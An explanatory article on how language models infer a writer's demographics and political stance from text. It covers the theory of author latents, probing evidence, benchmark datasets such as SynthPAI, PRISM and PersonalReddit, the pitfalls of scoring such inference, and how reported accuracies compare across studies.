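# How language models infer who wrote a text: identity, demographics and political stance

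## What text reveals about its writer, and why a text predictor learns it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from enormous quantities of text, to predict how a piece of text goes on. Such a model can often tell things about a writer that the text does not state, such as age, country, job or politics, and the strongest models can sometimes name the writer. Human readers do a good deal of this too, mostly without noticing. Take a short post, invented for the purpose:

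> Third week of the bridge being shut, so the lorries come past the ward windows all night. Came off a double at seven and the 38 never turned up, again. Mum reckons the buses were fine until they sold them off and she's not wrong. Meanwhile the council has written to us about the colour of our bins.

The writer says directly that the bridge is shut, that the bus did not come, and that they agree with their mother about the sale of the buses. A reader can infer other things from content clues, meaning the places, jobs and events in the text. "Ward" and "a double" suggest shift work in a hospital, though a nurse, a porter or a cleaner could have written either. Style clues such as "colour" and "Mum" point to Britain, or perhaps Ireland or Australia. "Lorries" does too, though it is both a content clue and a style clue. The least noticeable style clues are function words, the small grammatical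 words such as "of", "the" and "until", which researchers in stylometry (the statistical study of writing style) have long counted. Nothing in the post settles whether the writer is a man or a woman.

Working out the writer's country or job is *attribute inference*, which means finding a trait of the writer that the text does not state. Naming the individual who wrote the post would be *author identification*. Linking the post to another account of the same person, or linking a pseudonymous record to a real person, would be *re-identification*. The post also takes a *stance*, a position for or against a stated target, which here is the sale of the buses. An *ideology score* is a number that places a text or a person on a political scale such as left to right, and one complaint about buses is little evidence for assigning a score.

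### Why prediction rewards guessing the writer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During pre-training, the first phase of its training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of one bit and a probability of 1 gives none. The training text usually isn't labeled with its author.

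But different writers continue the same opening differently. If a body of text comes from several types of writer, the best possible prediction is a weighted average over the types:

P(next word | text) = Σ P(type | text) × P(next word | type, text)

where the sum runs over the types of writer. The vertical bar means "given". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used a formula of this kind, with a hidden "concept" behind each document, to explain how models pick up a task from a few examples. Their proof assumes a model that fits its training distribution exactly, which no real model does. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) labels the two factors "infer latent" and "condition on the latent", a latent being a hidden variable. When the hidden variable concerns the writer, and a model estimates it from the text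 and uses it to predict what comes next, it is an *author latent*.

Invented numbers make the reward visible. Suppose there are two equally common types of writer, British and American, and that at some point in a text "lorry" has a probability of 0.02 for the British type and 0.0005 for the American. Once the word has appeared, the British share is

0.5 × 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.0005) ≈ 0.976.

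A few lines later, the next word must be either "colour" or "color". British writers use "colour" with probability 0.95 and American writers with probability 0.05. A predictor that ignored the word "lorry" would give "colour" a probability of 0.5. A predictor that used it would give 0.976 × 0.95 + 0.024 × 0.05, or about 0.93, and its average penalty would drop from 1 bit to about 0.37. During training, a predictor can reduce its penalty in the same way wherever one type of writer would continue differently from another.

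The arithmetic also shows why weak style clues matter. "Lorry" is forty times likelier from the British type, so it multiplies the odds by 40. Ten small habits, each only one and a half times likelier, multiply the odds by about 58. (That assumes the habits are independent within each type, which real habits seldom quite are.)

We assumed equal shares of American and British writers for simplicity. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) audited six collections of training text and found that 72 to 80% of regional usage was American. If three in four writers are American, "lorry" raises the British share from 0.25 to 0.93, and "colour" raises it to 0.89. The American majority also affects what models write. When Nayeem and Rafiei asked GPT-4o to answer encyclopedic questions in British English, their classifier still labelled 45% of the answers American,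 down from 79%.

Knowing a document's source seems to help in real training runs. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that puts each document's web address before its text, which made pre-training up to 33% faster. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They generated artificial text from 32 possible grammars, each defined by five choices, and trained some models with labels for the grammar and some without. They then fitted *probes*, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). After five symbols of text, the activations of the model trained without labels carried information about the hidden grammar. For models trained with labels for three or more of the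 five choices, the probes were near chance, and these models needed prompts of 50 to 100 symbols to catch up. A model that is given the source benefits less from learning to infer it. Yet when Higuchi and colleagues withheld the labels at test time, all the models predicted the next symbol about equally well on average, so a good prediction score is weak evidence that a model has estimated the source.

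### Language models as models of agents

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) extended the argument from types of writer to writers' mental states. People write because they have beliefs, desires and an intention to communicate, but the training data contains only the resulting text. Andreas claimed that current models, when predicting text, sometimes infer "approximate, partial representations" of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced it. These representations then shape what the model writes, much as an author's state of mind shapes what the author writes.

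Andreas's demonstration used a toy encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, one third believe a different set B, and one third believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author and doesn't state that author's type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. A probe on the network's state at the fifth token of an article identified the author's type 98% of the time. That may be close to the ceiling. If A and B are equally large and do not overlap, and each token is one proposition, an ideal reader would also score about 98%, because one in sixteen of the authors who believe both sets would open with five propositions from a single set. When Andreas fixed the network's starting state at the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time.

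In a 2017 experiment, Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. One unit inside the model distinguished favourable from unfavourable reviews with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit at one extreme or the other made the model write praise or complaints. This is good evidence that a text predictor can learn a writer's attitude and use it when generating text. But sentiment is an easy property to learn, because reviews express it openly, while a post usually doesn't state its writer's income.

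Inferring an author's views does not give the model views of its own. Andreas says that the encyclopedia network has no coherent set of beliefs across samples; it starts with no particular author to imitate and settles on one as the tokens accumulate. He also concedes that the experiments show "narrow slices" of belief and intention, not general-purpose representations.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) built on this picture in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They group writers into *personas*, clusters with shared traits that a model can treat as one kind of speaker, and propose a *truthful persona* made up of writers who tend to say true things and share features of style. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the idea to chatbots in *The Persona Selection Model*. On their account, predicting a forum thread means simulating the people in it, and later training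 refines one such character into the assistant, though they are unsure how complete this account is. A chatbot's internal representation of the person it is talking to is called a *user model*.

### What the argument does not show

The weighted average describes an ideal predictor, but a real model can come close to it without storing anything like a list of writer types. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) points out that a statistician may describe the same document in two ways, either with a hidden context, drawn once, that changes all the word probabilities, or with early words that directly affect later ones. So a model that raises the probability of "colour" after "lorry" may have estimated that the writer is British, or may simply have learned that the two words often appear together.

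Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023), in *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models*, ran a test much like the worked example on T5, an older Google model. They gave it sentences such as "My preferred words are flavour, …, and tree" and measured the probability of each spelling in the gap. After a British spelling, T5 gave the next word's British spelling an average probability of 0.61, close to the 0.62 in its training text. With ten neutral words in between, the probability was 0.52, compared with 0.73 for separated words in the training text. They also tried invented words such as "glavour". If T5 had inferred a British writer, it should have favoured the British pattern there too, but it gave that pattern a probability of only 0.44. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that the effect rests largely on links between particular words. Those links may not explain all of it, since the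 British pattern's probability was even lower, at 0.32, after an American spelling. T5 and GPT-2, the other model they tested, are small by present standards, so the figures are out of date, but the invented-word test is still a good one.

There is better evidence that prediction can produce a running estimate of something hidden. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on symbols from a process with a few hidden states. An ideal observer of such a process keeps a probability for each state and updates it after every symbol. Shai and colleagues could read those probabilities off the network's activations. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, found the same in six ordinary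 open models that had never trained on the 40 processes tested. Their probes recovered the probabilities with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When they replaced the estimate inside a model with an unrelated one, the model's predictions got substantially worse. However, they had chosen processes that the models predicted well, and the input was 20,000 letters of F, Q and V rather than natural language.

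The match is weaker in text closer to real language. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had one model write ordinary-looking prose while a hidden variable with eight states influenced its word choice, then trained a small model on the result. The R² was 0.49. A probe identified the current state 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with access to the first model's probabilities. A control model trained on prose without any hidden variable also beat chance, because the variable influenced features that ordinary language already has. Probes for a writer's age will probably have the same problem.

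A model may also keep only as much of the hidden state as the next word requires. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested this on a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, and reports that the model's reconstructions of the board often recovered just "enough of" it to work out the legal moves. By analogy, a predictor might treat a nurse from Leeds and a nurse from Hull as the same writer if both would write the same next word. Shai and colleagues found the opposite in one of their processes, where the network kept estimates separate when they implied the same next symbol but different later ones. Which behaviour holds for human writers has to be tested, and it probably differs from trait to trait.

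### Four claims and how to test them

The claim that a model "knows" where the writer of the bus post lives has four possible meanings, and each needs a different test.

The weakest claim is that *the text contains the information*. A *simple baseline*, a classifier that sees only surface features such as word counts, can test this without a language model. If it can sort British posts from American ones, the information is there. If it fails, the information may still be there in a form that word counts miss. The baseline also sets the score that a language model has to beat.

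A stronger claim is that the model can *report* information about the writer when asked, and that its answers are right more often than a baseline's. The main problem in testing this is *contamination*. If the model's training data included the test texts or their answers, the model may recall what it appears to infer. Failure to answer is also ambiguous, because a chatbot may decline a question that it could answer.

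Researchers use probes to test whether a model internally represents a property of the writer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews how a high probe score can mislead. The probe may have memorised its training examples, and a probe can extract a good deal of information even from a network with random weights. Researchers therefore use controls, such as refitting the probe on shuffled labels. Even a sound probe result does not show that the model uses the property, because the probe is trained separately from the model.

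Showing that a representation changes what the model writes requires an intervention such as *steering*, which means shifting the model's activations along a chosen direction to see whether its output changes. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats steering and evidence in the prompt as two ways of shifting the same belief about hidden concepts. If pushing along a "British" direction turns "color" into "colour" and an equal push in a random direction does not, the model probably uses the representation. Even then, the model might give a wrong answer when asked where the writer lives.

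A classifier can score well because one answer is much more common than the others, so its scores need careful reading. *Precision* is the share of given answers that are right, and *recall* is the share of all cases that the method finds. *F1* is twice their product divided by their sum, so a low value of either lowers it. Nayeem and Rafiei tested their classifier of regional English on 1,500 news passages, half American and half British, and it had a precision of 90.67%, a recall of 96.25% and an F1 of 93.38. The *majority baseline* is the score from always giving the most common answer. On an even split its accuracy is 50%, and it rises as the split becomes uneven. If three in four passages were American, a program that always answered "American" would have an accuracy of 75%, a recall of 100% for American passages and an F1 of about 86.

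## Choosing test texts whose writers are known

To score a model's guesses about writers, a tester needs texts and the correct answers about who wrote them. Texts are easy to find, but the answers are harder to get because most people who write online don't attach their age or religion to what they write, and every way of finding out introduces its own errors.

### Where the correct answers come from

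The most direct method is to survey people about themselves and collect text from the same people. Some will misreport or decline to answer, and the tester still has to sort the answers into categories. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, let participants describe their ethnicity in their own words and got 264 different answers. When they used GPT-4 Turbo to group the answers, it would turn "american" into "white", so two of the researchers checked the groupings by hand. If a mistake like this went uncorrected, the tester would mark a model's right answer as wrong.

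A cheaper method is to label a user's posts with facts the user disclosed elsewhere. If someone writes "I'm 34" in one post, the tester can use that age as the label for their other posts. RedDust, one of the datasets that *SPARC* (2026) reviews, contains more than 300,000 Reddit users labelled by searching for phrases like this. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) uses PANDORA, a collection of real Reddit histories labelled from users' flair, the short tag beside a username. Disclosed ages go out of date, and a search for "I'm 34" also catches people quoting someone else.

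Human readers can also guess the trait from the text, as they did when labelling the 520 real Reddit profiles in PersonalReddit. The labels then record what a reader thought the text implied. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual set of short fictional texts, gives a text a gender label only if it contains a specific cue, and states that the labels describe the evidence in the text, not anyone's identity. If a reader and a model share a stereotype, the model's wrong guess can match the reader's wrong label and be scored as correct.

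*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) describes three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, who answered the same exam question about happiness. The collector recorded their ages at the time. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer, and three of the six models that Lee tested attributed it to one of the adults in more than 80% of trials. A human labeller who made the same guess would have put the wrong age in the answer key.

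Finally, testers may infer a writer's politics by treating everyone who posts in a partisan forum as a supporter, or by counting whose posts a person likes. *Does Twitter know your political views?* (2022) labelled Polish users by their likes for politicians. Its best result, an F1 of 0.85 from 13 posts, was for "well-defined users", whose likes went mostly to one party. Forum labels can be wrong because some people post there to argue, and likes don't clearly label someone who has political views but likes two parties' posts equally.

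### SynthPAI and its invented writers

A tester can avoid these problems by inventing the writers, since the tester then knows their traits. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* to build the SynthPAI dataset, which researchers can share without exposing anyone.

They had GPT-4 write 300 profiles and checked them by hand. Each profile gives an age, sex, income level, location, birthplace, education, occupation and relationship status. GPT-4 then described how that person would write on Reddit, and the profile and description became the instructions for a chatbot playing the person.

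The chatbots talked to each other in 103 simulated threads. Each thread began with a post on a topic likely to draw out one of the traits, and chatbots whose profiles suggested an interest in the topic took turns replying. Their instructions forbade them to repeat the profile word for word, but required that each reply "should strongly reflect your profile". In one example from Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues' slides, *SynthPAI*, a 45-year-old male technology executive, critical and fond of slang, comments that he has witnessed Silicon Valley's "bro culture" himself. The threads contain 7,823 comments, with a median length of 69 characters.

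GPT-4 also tagged each comment with the traits a reader could infer from it, producing 4,748 tags. A human reviewer then went through every comment, rejecting 676 of these tags and adding 658, for a new total of 4,730. Yukhymenko and colleagues combined the tags for each profile and found that the human labels matched the profile's actual traits 83% of the time, which gives a rough idea of how often reader-guessed labels are wrong. They kept only the 1,110 labels that matched, each with a difficulty rating from 1 to 5. Some later tests use fewer labels. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) and Khan and colleagues both count 700, so two scores "on SynthPAI" may not cover the same questions.

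To see whether the comments looked real, Yukhymenko and colleagues showed 40 people a mixture of SynthPAI and Reddit comments. The participants identified the source correctly 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance. But they judged one short comment at a time, so the result does not show that a whole comment history reads like the work of one person.

A more basic limit of synthetic text is that the trait is there because someone asked for it. GPT-4 wrote the text from its own associations with 60-year-old nurses, and a model that recovers the age and job has shown that it learned the same associations. SynthPAI cannot show whether real 60-year-old nurses mostly write like everyone else.

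Yukhymenko and colleagues tested 18 models on SynthPAI and found the same order of performance as on PersonalReddit. GPT-4's accuracy on each trait was within 12.5 percentage points of its accuracy on PersonalReddit. I think this is a good reason to use SynthPAI for comparing models. It is weaker evidence about real writers in general, because PersonalReddit's labels also come from readers looking for clues.

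Real text isn't always harder to profile than synthetic text. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o each user's whole history in a single prompt, and it scored 88.7% on SynthPAI's eight traits and 92.1% on age and sex in PANDORA. But the PANDORA users had written about 450 comments each, compared with about 26 per SynthPAI profile. In short chats, real text does seem harder. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) found that models struggled to infer users' traits from single real conversations, although earlier work had reported accurate inference from synthetic ones.

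### PRISM and its real participants

Some of those real conversations came from PRISM. In November and December 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 adults through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. They first completed a survey on their age, gender, education, employment, marital status, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency, and countries of birth and residence. They could answer "Prefer not to say" to any of these questions.

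Kirk and colleagues then asked each participant to have six conversations with chatbots on topics of their own choosing: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated the answers and continued with their favourite. 1,396 people reached this stage and held 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

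Kirk and colleagues wanted to know how people's preferences about chatbots differ. This suits a test of attribute inference, because nobody told the participants to write like people of their age or country. The sample is still far from representative of people in general. All the participants were paid crowdworkers, almost all wrote in English, 42% were born in the United States or Britain, and 59% had a degree. Asking them to discuss values and controversial topics probably also drew out more personal material than an ordinary chat would. The survey had no standard question about political views, so PRISM cannot be used to test guesses about them directly.

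### Checks before the test

The first step is to remove stated answers, because a model that reads "as a 34-year-old" and answers "34" has not inferred the age. Khan and colleagues removed direct self-disclosures from PANDORA, along with duplicate comments and users whose labels changed. Even SynthPAI needs this check, because one of its invented writers, a shopkeeper, complains that suppliers doubt her "cuz im mujer" (*mujer* is Spanish for "woman").

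Next, if the test involves training something, such as a simple baseline or a probe, the tester should split the data by author, not by text. Otherwise, a classifier trained on some of a user's comments can learn that whoever mentions a certain football club is 52, and repeat that age when tested on the user's other comments. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes classifiers that avoid this problem. They predict the traits of SynthPAI's 300 writers from the running memory some models keep while reading, and each prediction was for a writer absent from the training data. The predicted ages were off by 6.56 years on average, against 11.30 for always guessing the median age of the training writers.

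Topic can also reveal who the writer is. Kirk and colleagues found that older participants talked more about elections and travel, and younger ones more about finding a job. A model could therefore guess "young" from a question about CVs while ignoring how the person writes. This is a problem only if the test is meant to show that writing style, rather than the text as a whole, reveals age. To control for topic, the tester can give everyone the same question, as in Lee's exam, or compare people who chose the same topic. PRISM has some natural comparisons of the second kind. In one group of near-identical prompts asking whether God exists, seven of the writers were religious and seven were not.

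The fourth check is for contamination. PRISM has been public since April 2024 and SynthPAI since June 2024, so newer models may have trained on the texts and their labels. Testers can avoid this by using text written after the model's training data ends, or unpublished text, such as the private peer reviews in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026). Private text can later become public, though. Lee printed the three exam answers with the students' ages, so later models may have trained on both.

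This check rules out memory of the text, but not knowledge of its writer. A model cannot have memorised a famous novelist's unpublished letter, but it may recognise her style from her books and then recall her age from a biography. It would then have identified the author, and the tester would learn little about whether it could work out a stranger's age. Conversely, a model might recite an anonymous post word for word and have no information about who wrote it. Anyone testing attribute inference should therefore choose writers who have published little under their own names, or at least check whether the model can name them.

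### The majority baseline, worked through

The last check is to report the majority baseline. PRISM's survey has 969 White participants, 122 Black, 122 Hispanic and 95 Asian, or 1,308 in these four groups. A program that ignores the text and always answers "White" is right 74.1% of the time. The table compares this baseline with an invented classifier that correctly labels half of each smaller group but mislabels a fifth of the White participants, with those errors split evenly among the other groups.

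| Score | Always "White" | Invented classifier |
|---|---|---|
| F1, White | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| F1, Black | 0 | 0.49 |
| F1, Hispanic | 0 | 0.49 |
| F1, Asian | 0 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy | 74.1% | 72.2% |
| Micro F1 | 0.741 | 0.722 |
| Macro F1 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

*Micro F1* pools all the guesses before calculating precision and recall. When every person has one true group and gets one guess, each error counts once against precision (for the group guessed) and once against recall (for the group missed), so micro F1 equals accuracy. *Macro F1* is the unweighted average of the groups' F1 scores. It gives the 95 Asian participants as much weight as the 969 White ones, which is why the program with no skill does so badly on it.

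Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, to guess seven traits from PRISM conversations. Its micro F1 for ethnicity was 68.4 out of 100, lower than the 73.2 it would have scored by always guessing the largest group. Kimi beat this majority baseline only for gender and English proficiency. A micro F1 below the baseline shows that the guesses are poor overall, but the model may still have some skill, as the invented classifier does even though it also loses to the baseline on micro F1. Macro F1 or the scores for each group are needed to tell whether the model can infer anything about the trait.

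### How selection makes inference look easy

Even when a test passes all five checks, its score can mislead because of who is in it. People who disclose a trait probably also leave more clues to it. *I Won the Election!* (2021) reports results for an older tool, not a language model, that guesses Twitter users' politics. The tool was right for 92% of US senators and 85% of users who stated their politics, but for 80.5% of a broader sample of 200 users. *Party Prediction for Twitter* (2023) points out that researchers had tested almost all earlier methods on people who discuss politics.

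Choosing texts because they contain clues has a similar effect. SynthPAI's 300 profiles contain 2,400 facts, and its 1,110 labels cover 46% of them. For the rest, the reviewer either noticed no clue or guessed wrong. Only 36 profiles have a label for place of birth, and 141 for sex. A model that gets the sex right for 90% of those 141 profiles and guesses at random for the other 159 would be right for about 69% of all 300.

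Selection can also make inference look harder than it is. Lee chose the three exam answers because their style is unusual for the writers' ages, and three texts can't show how common such writers are. Accuracy also depends on the form of the question. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, matched the 17-year-old's answer to the right label in 33 of 36 trials when it could choose among the three students. When it had to estimate his age without options, it was right only 26% of the time, even though Lee accepted any estimate within three years. To get an accuracy figure that applies to ordinary text, a tester has to choose the writers first and keep their texts whether or not they contain a clue.

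## Asking a model for a writer's age, sex, location, income and education

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues showed nine language models the comments of real Reddit users and asked for eight traits of each writer: age, sex, location, place of birth, relationship status, education, occupation and income. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right for 85.5% of the traits scored, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2%. These results are for 2023 models and depend heavily on which traits Staab and colleagues chose to score.

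### How the PersonalReddit test worked

Staab and colleagues began with Reddit comments from 2012 to early 2016. They kept those from 381 forums where people were likely to reveal one of the eight traits, such as forums for a city, a profession or new parents, which left about 1.6 million users. They built PersonalReddit, a set of 520 profiles and 5,814 comments, from random draws of these users. Two of the researchers read every profile and wrote down whatever traits they could work out. They could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine for hard cases. The models received only the comments and their dates.

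The readers rated each label for certainty and for difficulty, both from 1 to 5. At difficulty level 1, the writer states the trait, as in "I am 19 years old". At level 2, the trait follows easily from the text, as when someone mentions "my wife and I". Level 3 takes some reasoning, such as working out an age from when the writer finished school. Level 4 needs a search engine, and level 5 needs both a search and a lot of thought. Of the 1,184 labels, 311 (about a quarter) are at level 1, where the model only had to read the answer rather than infer it.

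Staab and colleagues scored only the 1,066 labels that the reader was at least "quite certain" of. They asked each model to reason step by step and give three guesses in order. An age counted as right if it fell within five years of the label. For places and jobs, they compared the wording first, then had GPT-4 judge whether unmatched answers meant the same thing, and checked the rest by hand. They put an answer of "Ohio" for someone in Cleveland in a separate "less precise" category and did not count it as right.

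Larger models did better. The smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), scored 51%, and the 70-billion version scored 66%. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income. Its overall accuracy of 85.5% is calculated across all labels, nearly half of which concern sex or location, two traits it inferred well. Weighting the eight traits equally lowers the figure to 81%.

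The total also covers only 1,066 of the 4,160 traits a model might have to guess (eight for each of 520 profiles), or 26%. GPT-4 correctly guessed 85.5% of the 1,066, which a human reader had already worked out with some confidence. Its accuracy on the rest is unknown because those traits have no known answers.

### The comparison with people

GPT-4's accuracy score measures how often it agreed with a careful human reader, because human labels were the answer key. Staab and colleagues describe this accuracy as close to that of humans, but the humans scored 100% by definition, so no model could have beaten them. To see how often two readers agree, they labelled about a quarter of the data a second time. The two readers agreed on 222 of the 246 labels where both were at least quite certain. GPT-4 matched 92.7% of those 222, so some of its apparent errors are probably errors in the key, although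 labels that two people agree on are probably also easier.

A second test avoids this problem for sex. PAN, a yearly contest in analysing authorship, had released sets of 100 tweets from each of 3,000 people, half of them men and half women. GPT-4 identified the writer's sex correctly for 90.2% of a sample of 1,900. The best text-only entry in the 2018 contest, a model trained for the task, scored 82.2% on a different sample. GPT-4's result is better evidence that it can infer a writer's sex than its 97.8% on PersonalReddit, because men and women were about evenly represented.

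The comparison of time and cost is more reliable, although it somewhat overstates GPT-4's speed advantage. Labelling took two people a week, or 112 working hours in total. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes, which makes it about 240 times faster. At $20 an hour, the human labour would have cost roughly $2,250, about 100 times the $20 or so spent on GPT-4. But GPT-4 processed eight profiles at once. A single profile took a person about 13 minutes and GPT-4 5 to 20 seconds, so one at a time it was perhaps 40 to 155 times faster. The human time also included rating difficulty and certainty. Even so, a model makes profiling far cheaper, and prices have fallen since.

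### What newer models score

Staab and colleagues kept PersonalReddit private to protect the people in it, so outsiders cannot run newer models on it. They published 525 synthetic examples instead. GPT-4 scored 73.7% on these overall, with scores falling from 94.7% at difficulty 1 to 64.7% at difficulty 5. Later researchers have used these examples, SynthPAI or their own data.

Open models seem to have stayed well behind GPT-4 on such tests. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that the open models they tested were around 50% accurate before they applied any defence. Khan and colleagues measured GPT-4o's accuracy on SynthPAI at 88.7%, slightly above GPT-4's 85.5%, but they used looser scoring. They accepted a place if the model got the wider region right, an answer that Staab and colleagues would have set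 aside as less precise.

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, tested chats instead of posts. They took 240 profiles from a US government health survey and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play each person in a conversation with a supportive chatbot. Claude was told to treat personal information as private by default. A separate model then tried to infer 21 attributes, including age, sex, occupation and severity of depression. Where it made an inference, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time and one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time, which is close to the pattern in PersonalReddit. But it recovered only 33 to 41% of each profile. These figures are consistent with the model answering for about 43% of the attributes and leaving the rest blank. Its precision was high but its recall was low,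 so reporting precision alone would greatly overstate how much the model inferred correctly. The test also shares a weakness with SynthPAI, because the people were simulated and one language model was interpreting clues written by another.

Real users have been easiest to study when they agree to ask a chatbot about themselves. Seki and Tahara (2026), in *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, recruited 15 people in Japan who had paid for ChatGPT for more than six months. Each asked GPT-5.2 for a profile based on their past conversations, with stated facts separated from inferences, and then rated it from 1 to 6. The slower "Thinking" version got a 5 or 6 for 72% of its inferences. It declined to infer a place of origin for seven of the 15 people, a gender for six and an age for five, but it described everyone's personality and values.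 High ratings for those descriptions are weak evidence of accuracy, because people can easily agree with a vague description of their character, whereas they can check a guess about their age. The figures for single traits are also rough, since there were only 15 participants.

### Writers who reported their own traits

Some tests check a model's answers against traits that writers reported themselves, rather than against a reader's guesses. *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, used essays and self-reported traits from 2012 profiles on the dating site OKCupid. It tested GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4, on about 300 words per person. For gender, the researchers first removed profiles containing words that gave it away, which lowered accuracy only from 90% to 88%. In the main results, GPT-3.5 was right about gender for 86% of writers, ethnicity for 82% and education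 for 79%, all well above the baselines. For sexual orientation it scored 67%, far below the 93% that always answering "straight" would score.

The researchers also checked how reliable the model's probabilities were, using the *Brier score*. This adds up the squared gaps between the probability given to each answer and the truth, which is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a wrong one made with complete certainty scores 2. Asked whether writers were over 30, GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time against a baseline of 53%, yet its Brier score of 0.53 was slightly worse than the baseline's 0.50. Overconfidence can cause this, since a model that always claims 95% certainty and is right 66% of the time scores about 0.62, while one that always says fifty-fifty scores 0.50. The researchers then *calibrated* the probabilities, adjusting them to match how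 often the model was actually right. This improved the Brier score for age to 0.31 but barely changed accuracy, which rose to 67%.

Dating profiles are an easy case, since people write them to describe themselves, and GPT-3.5 may have seen these ones in training. To check both points, the researchers tried newer student essays on set topics. Accuracy on gender fell to 80%, still far better than chance. They found no clear difference between GPT-3.5 and a 2024 version of GPT-4, contrary to the trend in Staab and colleagues' results. In a later note, the post's author predicts that current models would do much better and suggests repeating the test with them.

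Neplenbroek and colleagues ran a harder test in 2026 on the PRISM chats, whose participants had stated their traits in a survey. They gave Kimi K2.6 one conversation at a time and asked it to choose an option for each of seven traits. It answered for 7,481 of the 8,011 conversations and refused the rest, most of which were on controversial topics. The table compares its results with those of the other two studies. Figures in parentheses are each study's reported baselines, and a dash means the study did not test the trait.

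| Trait | Staab and colleagues: GPT-4, Reddit comments | *Language Models Model Us*: GPT-3.5, dating essays | Neplenbroek and colleagues: Kimi K2.6, single chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 97.8% | 86% (50.4%) | 58.6% (49.8%) |
| Age | 78.3% | 66% (53.2%) | 50.5% (52.8%) |
| Education | 67.8% | 79% (55.6%) | 33.0% (59.7%) |
| Relationship or marital status | 91.5% | – | 58.3% (59.3%) |
| Ethnicity | – | 82% (60.2%) | 68.4% (73.2%) |
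| Location | 86.2% | – | – |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | – | – |
| Occupation | 71.6% | – | – |
| Income | 62.5% | – | – |
| Sexual orientation | – | 67% (93%) | – |
| Religion | – | – | 58.8% (59.9%) |
| English proficiency | – | – | 70.4% (58.9%) |

Kimi beat the majority baseline only for gender and English proficiency. It answered "male", "18–34 years old" and "native speaker" too often. On education it did no better than picking one of the three options at random.

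A model's activations might encode a trait that its answers don't reveal, so Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, using PRISM and a second collection of real chats. In some of the later layers, the probes beat the baselines for nearly every trait, so the activations contained some information about the writer. But the scores were low. When the probe had to choose among all the groups, the best macro F1 was around 40 out of 100. With two groups of equal size, where guessing scores about 50, the best was around 70. English proficiency was again the easiest trait to infer. Neplenbroek and colleagues did not probe Kimi, and a larger model may encode more than these two do.

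### Why the scores are so far apart

In 2023, 98% of the labels GPT-4 gave for writers' sex were correct, while a much newer model scored 59% in 2026. Models did not get worse in between, and four differences between the tests probably explain most of the gap.

One difference is the amount of text. A PersonalReddit profile has 11 comments on average and can run to four or five pages, whereas Kimi saw a single conversation. More text should help because weak clues add up, and some direct evidence supports this. A note added to *Language Models Model Us* describes an experiment in which 19 people chatted with a model while probes estimated their traits. Average accuracy rose from about 55% to 80% as the chats grew longer, but the participants could see the estimates and may have changed how they wrote.

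A bigger difference, I suspect, is selection for clues. The PersonalReddit readers labelled someone's sex only if they could work it out, which they did for 311 of the 520 profiles. Kimi had to answer for everyone. Suppose that a model is right 97.8% of the time when a text contains a clear clue, and otherwise does only as well as the majority baseline of 49.8%. Kimi's overall score of 58.6% would then require clear clues in about 18% of chats:

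0.18 × 97.8 + 0.82 × 49.8 ≈ 58.4.

The real split is surely less tidy, but the example shows that both results could be correct even if the models are equally able. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* shows the same effect using classifiers that read a model's running memory. The classifiers were scored on all 300 SynthPAI writers, including those who had left no obvious clue to their age, and came within five years for 47.7% of them. Always guessing the median age would have come that close for 24.0%.

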